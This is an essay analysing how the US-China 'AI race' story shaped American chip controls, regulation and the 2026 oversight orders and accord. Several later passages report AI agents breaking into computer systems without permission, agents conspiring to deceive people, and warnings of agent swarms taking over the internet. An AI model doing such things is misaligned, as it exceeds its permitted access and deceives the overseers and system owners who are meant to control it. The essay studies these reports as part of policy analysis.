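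In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the race story official backing. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. The commission warned that America was not prepared enough to compete with China. It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and build closer ties with AI companies, and that the government tighten controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, won large defence contracts in these years. The Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the commission.

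### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This probably changed what AI developers could do more than any other decision connected with the race story.

The evidence of how the story reached the decision is also better than usual, because the people who told it moved into government. Transformer, relying on a WIRED report, traces the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission and had studied existential risk at Oxford.

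It is less clear which version of the story these officials acted on. Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove the controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the China analyst Paul Triolo describes a zero-sum view that has taken over Washington, in which whoever first builds something like AGI wins. But the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer also reports that senior officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release.

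Phenomenal World offers a more ordinary explanation. The pandemic had made the administration worry about supply chains, and Congress had just passed a large programme to support American chipmaking. An official who had never thought about AGI could still have wanted to keep the best chips away from the Chinese army. Belief in a race to AGI probably explains more about the last two years of Biden's presidency. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every conversation with his senior advisers came back to China, and that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

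The controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chinese companies adapted by designing models that needed less computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly competitive with OpenAI's. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Phenomenal World argues that the controls failed whether or not this is true, because DeepSeek either got the chips or didn't need them. That doesn't follow, because a company that gets some chips illegally, at a high price, may still have far fewer than it wants.

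### A call for another Manhattan Project

In 2024 the narrow version of the race story reached a much larger audience. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they became more democratic.

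In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The original Manhattan Project also began as a race against a country, Germany, that turned out not to be racing.

This most dramatic form of the story seems to have changed government policy the least. The commission could only recommend, and the strategy the Trump administration published eight months later left private companies to build advanced AI. Investors may have responded more. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Anyone who believed his forecast would want to own such companies, so his investments don't show that he was insincere.

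### The 2025 Action Plan

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The government then asked for public comments, and companies put their requests in the same terms. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it as a reason for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to using AI, but also to be able to assess powerful systems quickly.

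The Action Plan appeared that July, and its first line placed the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster data centre construction, pressure on states not to regulate AI, and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department.

Companies got much of what they had asked for, and Transformer points out that they had close ties to the officials involved. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, had invested in several AI companies. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the science adviser Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI. But the companies may have been telling the administration what it already believed. Trump had announced the goal of dominance before they sent in their comments, and Google's submission quoted his phrase.

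### An argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that in a race every month gained is worth more to national security than any safety that regulation could provide. Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow developers significantly, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

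Abiri cites how quickly Chinese models caught up as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare different models' answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Yet America had about ten times as much computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

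The figures show that a rival can soon match what today's chatbots do. The figures are weaker evidence about dangerous or strategic abilities, which such comparisons don't measure. If AI also speeds up AI research, as some advocates of racing expect, a lead of a few months could grow.

Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers down comes mostly from other industries. For example, the US drug regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, even as approvals rose. So well-funded regulators with clear deadlines can work quickly.

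One of Abiri's AI examples is less helpful to the argument. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they assessed it. The review supports Abiri's point that China isn't a "wild west", but it also shows that rules can cause delays, and six months is a long time in a field where leads may last only months.

On security, Abiri argues that racing gives adversaries the same dangerous capabilities soon afterwards, while deregulation removes the means of dealing with them. For example, a government can't easily trace deepfakes if nobody has to label AI-generated content. This is a good reason to reject the claim that regulation always weakens a country, but it doesn't show that every proposed rule would make the country safer.

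California's SB 1047 is the best-known bill that opponents argued against by invoking a race with China. It would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that his stated objection was that the bill's standards depended only on a model's size and the computing power behind it. He had also signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month. Newsom may have wanted to protect Californian companies whether or not there was a race, so the veto is weak evidence that the story about China influenced his decision.

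In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that America would lose to China without it. An advertisement quoted in Lawfare said "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House passed the ban in May as part of a large budget bill, but Congress did not enact the ban.

Opponents of regulation have also cited China in contradictory ways, both because it regulates AI too much and because it supposedly doesn't regulate it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. At one hearing, a chief executive warned senators against adopting the kind of regulations China had. Yet when Sacks defended the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025, he complained that the order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China has had binding rules on generative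 AI since 2023, although it dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Much of the criticism of the narrow story comes from one small group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), and wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026) with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* compares the talk of a race with what China is doing and argues that a race to decisive strategic advantage is a dangerous fiction, because believing in it could bring the race about. *When the Chips Are Down* traces how American technology companies have used the story to promote policies such as export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The paper is better evidence of who told the story than of its influence on officials.

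Transformer isn't an independent source either. Its article is based mainly on the 2026 paper and shares an author with it, and Hashim is Transformer's editor. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. The same foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded CSET and RAND, which the article names among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. Transformer is therefore criticising some of its own funder's grantees, which counts in its favour. But Abiri also cites Ó hÉigeartaigh, as do Rendall and colleagues, so several works that reach the same conclusion about China don't amount to several separate investigations. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed a wider literature and also found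 many ways to challenge the related idea of an AI cold war.

Chinese policy offers fairly strong evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses mainly on spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with demographic change. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this wording does not suggest a crash programme, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Beijing's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whereas Americans who expect AI to give a decisive advantage usually compare it to nuclear weapons.

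China is also spending less. According to Phenomenal World, four American companies were spending $320 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, while all of China was forecast to spend $98 billion on AI. President Xi Jinping had tried to slow investment because he feared a glut, and many new Chinese data centres stood partly idle. According to Transformer, the government had made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state programme to build AGI would need to do.

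But some Chinese actors do want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said so. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, shares Silicon Valley's goal of AGI but doubts that larger language models will achieve it. He thinks AGI needs a body to act in the world. Xi told officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. Williams (2025) writes that Xi's determination is driving the Communist Party, cities and companies to outpace the United States.

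The figures for computing and money are harder to interpret than the critics suggest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. American export controls are one reason they have fewer chips. China's modest effort may therefore partly reflect limited resources rather than a lack of ambition. The American government hasn't pooled its country's computing power either, so by that test neither state is racing to AGI, although American companies certainly are.

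A secret Chinese programme is possible, since the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme from the West for years. But a programme on the scale of America's largest AI projects would need enormous data centres and many scarce chips, which are harder to hide than a laboratory.

Public evidence shows that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies hope to build AGI, but there is little sign that the state has organised itself to get there first. That could change quickly, and American policy could contribute. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, and the race story hasn't prevented all cooperation. In September 2026 the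 two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### The case for racing anyway

Some arguments for racing don't depend on China seeking AGI today. One is that China would break any agreement to slow down. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that American companies would mostly obey the agreement's rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't obey them. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour under arms control. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas, including foundation models and hardware, so a general slowdown would help China catch up.

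Advocates also argue that chip controls work. At a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, the technology analyst Lindsay Gorman and the former congressman Will Hurd argued that the controls could give the United States a real advantage. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is unusually good evidence, because a Chinese company gains little by telling Americans that their policy hurts. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) describes a congressional hearing on chip smuggling. The smuggling also suggests that Chinese buyers can't easily do without the chips.

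The argument from values is that somebody will lead in AI, and a democracy would be less likely to abuse the position. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". The argument applies whether China wants AGI or just very good AI for surveillance and war. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the superpowers are already in a barely controlled race, limited only by money and physics, in which case calling the race a fiction won't stop it (Ferguson, 2026).

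The strongest reason to race is that if America underestimates China, an authoritarian state could gain a lead that nobody can reverse, while overestimating China would waste money. A cautious government might then prefer to race even if it thought such a lead unlikely.

These arguments make a good case for controlling chip exports and protecting American models from theft, but a weaker one for abandoning safety rules at home. If China is as far behind as the National Institute for Public Policy believes, America has some time for testing. Distrust of China is a reason to demand inspections before agreeing to a joint slowdown, but American companies can test their own models without China's agreement. Overestimating China could waste money, and it could also lead both countries to take more risks with systems that nobody can control.

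### One story, opposite policies

Biden's officials used the race story to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and Trump's officials later used it to justify selling China more of them.

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in spring 2025, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. That summer the administration allowed sales again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump personally. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America wanted to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, called the decision "a strategic misstep".

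Both sides said they wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about what winning meant.

| | Winning means reaching AGI first | Winning means supplying the world's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent supporters | Many Biden officials, Anthropic | Sacks, Lutnick, Nvidia |
| Typical view of AGI | It may come soon and suddenly | It isn't around the corner |
| View of control over possession | America can keep the best chips from China | China will make its own chips if it can't buy American ones |
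| Policy on chips for China | Withhold them | Sell some of them |

Some advocates fall between the two columns. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* accepts efforts to undermine China's ambitions but argues that they won't be enough unless American technology also spreads abroad. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) is closer to the right-hand column, and warns that heavy-handed intervention to slow China is likely to backfire. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea what winning would look like.

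Chinese officials soon resisted the plan to make their country dependent on American chips. Lutnick's remark offended them, because people in China remember the opium trade, and they told developers not to buy the H20. According to Phenomenal World, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later. If China's leaders had put racing to AGI above everything else, they would hardly have turned down chips that their own companies wanted. But they may have thought that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers and make the country stronger in the long run.

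The race story can explain why AI got so much attention in Washington, and why people with very different aims all talk about China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks told Transformer. The story also makes some options harder to defend, such as accepting that the two countries will be roughly equal. But if it can justify both withholding chips and selling them, it can't explain why a government chose one or the other. Similarly, in Khong's account of Vietnam, the Munich analogy could explain why Johnson fought but not how.

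The choice between the two chip policies must therefore have depended on something else, possibly beliefs about AGI. If AGI is near, a chip sold today could help a rival win, but if AGI is far away, losing a customer may matter more. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", which fits the policy of selling chips.

Commercial interests are the other possible explanation, and the timing supports it. In March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware. By September, industry leaders were publicly urging the government to seize the chance to spread American technology abroad. DeepSeek's breakthrough came before March, so it can't easily explain the change. The companies may have waited until it was politically safe to ask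 for what they had always wanted.

Researchers could test whether beliefs about AGI, the race story or Nvidia's lobbying best explains the policy by comparing officials within the Trump administration, who disagree about AGI but mostly share a view of China. If officials who expect AGI soon want to withhold chips from China and the others want to sell them, regardless of their ties to industry, then beliefs about AGI are the best explanation.

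## Have warnings about losing control of AI led governments to restrain it?

Governments have heard the race story, but many AI researchers and some heads of AI companies have also warned them that developers may be unable to make very capable AI do what they intend. Governments have so far responded mainly with tests, reports and voluntary promises.

### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter to AI laboratories. It asked them to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. If they didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Unlike the biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, these laboratories were commercial rivals. None announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

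On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. They wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no proposal, so a politician could agree with it without committing to anything.

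Britain provides the clearest evidence that these warnings reached someone in power. On 26 October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech and said that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. Six days later his government opened the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. But Sunak also said in his speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. His belief in the danger helps explain why Britain held the summit and set up an institute to test AI, but neither required companies to do anything.

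President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies share safety test results for their most capable models before release (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing*, 2026). Its definition of these models gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Officials who worried only about jobs or discrimination would have had no reason to include the last one. The order's wording is better evidence than its timing that warnings about losing control influenced it, because ChatGPT's success would have put AI on any president's agenda that year.

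It is hard to say which version of the story about losing control of AI influenced Biden. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, and that it gave him more to worry about.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement to share test results. At an AI summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance said that fretting about safety would not win the future of AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

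America's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute has survived as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an officially independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request has raised concerns about the center's independence.

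### The order that Trump postponed

By spring 2026, Trump's officials wanted to restore something like the early look at new models that he had abolished. A legal briefing on Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had refused to release Mythos to the public because of this danger, although some cybersecurity experts told Freifeld, Godoy and colleagues at Reuters that the fears were overstated.

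According to Engadget, the order would originally have required companies to share advanced models with the government before launch. Officials then made sharing voluntary, for up to 90 days before release, and the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump postponed signing the order on 21 May, citing America's lead over China. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which retells a Washington Post report, describes the objections to the order, most of them made by David Sacks, and the replies.

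| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| Companies would not dare release a model without clearance, so the voluntary scheme would be compulsory in practice | The draft ruled out licensing |
| Reviews would hold up minor updates | Only frontier models counted |
| A later administration could turn the scheme against the industry | A later administration would not be bound by this order anyway |
| Long reviews would help China catch up | Without reviews, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure |

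Only the last objection is about China, and the order's supporters answered it with their own argument about China. As with chip sales, the race story could have justified either decision.

The Post's sources said that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied Trump before he decided. Both deny it. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said he still didn't know what was in the order, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards. The industry was also divided. *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, in The Decoder, cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order, while a government official dismissed it as something the "doomers" wanted.

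### What became of the order

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme that works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
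3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose the partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, not at its public release. A participating company may therefore show the government a model well over a month before that release, so the cut from 90 days may matter less than it seems.

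The order treats AI mainly as a tool that attackers could use. The NSA's test measures only hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order directs prosecutors to pursue criminals who use AI agents to break into computers, but it has no provision for an agent that breaks in without anyone telling it to.

Outsiders have little way of knowing whether the scheme has changed anything. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many of the scheme's details were still confidential.

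The government took a much tougher step the same month it promised not to require licences. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the White House banned two advanced Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks in June because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law because the United States has no specific AI safety law. The ban did restrain AI, but the main concern was again what people might do with the models.

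### Calls to slow down

Between July and September, controlling how AI systems operate became a more practical concern. AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, in some cases during their developers' own tests. Garekar writes that the hacks showed agents could conspire to deceive people. Public warnings in these months included an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China, because voluntary action by one company would not be enough.

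Amodei's position had changed considerably since 2023, when he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. The warning was also more specific than those of 2023. It gave a date and drew on recent incidents. Among his competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

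Trump replied the next day that he wanted America to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were talking about "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks, which is a different argument because it treats the danger as a reason to race instead of dismissing it as imaginary.

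The next day, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a conference audience could hear, and said that robots would not take over the world. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more receptive. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but not if they meant losing America's edge over China.

### An accord in place of a law

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make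 the commitments law.

A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg started thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. According to Dagens PS's *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar*, a Swedish retelling of a Wall Street Journal report, Huang and Zuckerberg criticised Amodei's warnings in private, and Trump rejected demands for binding laws.

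The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, so the new name also covers ordinary AI products. Two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, Trump gave all AI a name that suggests enormous power. The order imposes no duties on companies, but it requires a proposal for a new legal definition, which could eventually change which products existing laws cover.

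Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force to carry out the accord. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in the Cabinet. Officials had earlier circulated a draft order for somewhat firmer oversight, which would have created a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the best models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may still let the industry set one up.

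The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the task force and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how its controls will ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

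The phrase about unexpected access closely matches the summer's incidents, and the June order contains nothing like it. This is fairly good evidence that the incidents, or the warnings about them, influenced what the government asked for. However, the government did not demand a slowdown or make the request compulsory.

The companies choose their own auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter point out that such commitments can still gradually change what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter if a model causes damage and the victims sue.

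### Talks with China

The story that people could lose control of AI also reached American diplomacy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders made that agreement when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, was broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

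Trump also said that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. But in Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The military promise does not address most of the control problem. Even if a human approves every air strike, an AI agent in a company's data centre could still do something nobody approved. Neither government has explained how it would check whether the other was keeping the promise.

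On the day the leaders met, a new American rule took effect that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the Chinese government could see a fight inside the American administration and didn't know whom to talk to.

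### The same warnings in Europe and the states

The EU responded with binding rules, largely because it had already started work on a law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. The European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating the text when the 2023 warnings came, and they added duties for developers of general-purpose models. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was available when the problem got attention. The Act entered into force in 2024, and Gulf News notes that it requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report incidents.

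European governments worried about competition too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, partly to protect European start-ups. The final law imposed duties on these developers anyway, though lighter ones than some members of Parliament had wanted. Europe also had fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States, so either its institutions or its weaker competitive position could explain why the outcomes differed. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks but does not stop them from building more powerful models.

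American states are a better comparison because they share a country and many of the same companies. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model. California did this even though several of the companies with the most to lose are based there and opponents of SB 1047 had warned that the bill would help China. New York has also passed a law on frontier models.

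The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an order on overriding them, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Members of both parties in Congress have drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state laws in return for a federal framework.

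### Why was Washington's response so weak?

Concern about the race with China may have limited how much of the companies' time the government was willing to take, without deciding whether it would act at all. Trump cited America's lead over China when he postponed the order in May, and again when he rejected a slowdown in September, which suggests that the race story outweighed the control story. But he signed a very similar order twelve days after the postponement, and the lead can't have changed much in that time.

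A comparison of the main measures of 2026 supports a more specific version of this explanation.

| Measure | Binding? | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| June order on early access | No | Hackers and hostile states misusing a model |
| June ban on two Anthropic models | Yes, for about two weeks | People getting round a model's safeguards |
| September accord | No | Models doing things their developers didn't intend |
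| November chip rule | Yes | Chinese companies getting access to chips |

The US government imposed binding measures only when it was worried about who might use AI or chips, and accepted promises when it was worried about what AI might do by itself. Both binding measures hurt an American company, so deference to business can't explain the whole pattern. The law may explain some of it, because export controls already give the government power over who gets a technology, while no federal statute gives it similar power over how a model behaves. But four measures are very few to generalise from.

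Distrust of the people giving the warnings is another plausible explanation. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he sought rules that would handicap newer competitors. Sacks added that AI companies could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it could equally be a reason to believe them, since people rarely invent a danger when the resulting regulation could ruin their own business.

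The accord fits this explanation. Amodei had asked for outside scrutiny and a slowdown. Zuckerberg, who opposed the slowdown, reportedly brought Trump a text with outside audits and no slowdown, and Trump signed it within days. Trump may have accepted outside audits from Zuckerberg that he would have refused from Amodei, or he may have preferred the weaker proposal. But officials acted on Anthropic's warnings about Mythos despite their distrust. Trump may also not believe that AI could escape control, in which case he would have rejected the warning whoever gave it.

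Defenders of the administration could argue that voluntary steps were all that politics allowed. Garekar describes Congress as divided over AI, with no firm plans to regulate it and elections less than seven weeks away. They could also point to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), which reports that officials had met almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails.

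This explains the lack of a federal law better than it explains the weakness of the orders, because a president could do more than ask for voluntary steps. Biden had compelled companies to share test results without a new law, Trump's officials banned two models without one, and an early version of the 2026 order would have made sharing compulsory. Courts might have struck down broader use of these powers, but the administration didn't test them. Trump may have been unwilling to sign anything beyond voluntary steps.

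The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so there will soon be more evidence on whether the main obstacle to a binding law was Republican control of Congress or Trump's belief in an AI race. If it was Republican control, such a law should become more likely from January 2027, although most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. If it was Trump's belief, he would probably veto any such bill that Congress passed.

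## Is overstating a technology's power worse than understating it?

Many critics of the AI industry think that exaggerating what AI can do is dangerous in itself because it pushes governments into a race. Their argument has five premises:

1. Claims about AI's power exceed the evidence.
2. Policymakers believe these claims.
3. Policymakers also believe that they can control the technology and that a rival is close behind.
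4. So they race.
5. The race does more harm than the technology would have done otherwise.

The third and fifth premises matter most. A government that thinks AI is enormously powerful but sees no close rival has time to be careful. A government that doubts whether anyone can operate AI safely has a reason to slow down, unless it expects someone else to build it anyway.

The fifth premise is hard to combine with the first. If AI is much weaker than governments believe, racing to build it may waste money without doing much other damage. The argument works best for a technology that is less decisive than people think but still dangerous when they rush to build it. For example, an unreliable system for choosing military targets could start a war even if it never helped anyone win one.

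Exaggeration isn't necessary for a race, because governments that believed accurate claims about a very powerful technology could race just as hard. Whether the claims are exaggerated still matters, because if they are false, better information might stop the race.

### The case against exaggeration

In a 2023 editorial, Nature's editors wrote that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations", according to an extract published by the AI Now Institute. They added that this image helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks.

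The editors drew on conversations with AI researchers and ethicists, who know more about the public debate than about how defence ministries reason. The editors also warned that a race in military AI had already begun. Armies can want better drones without believing in an all-powerful machine, so talk of doomsday may contribute little to that race.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. But they expect its effects to come slowly, because companies have to turn new abilities into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

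*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when laboratories develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. It describes superintelligence as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and argues that people can control AI without first solving alignment. If this is right, America gains little lasting power by building a better model a few months before China does.

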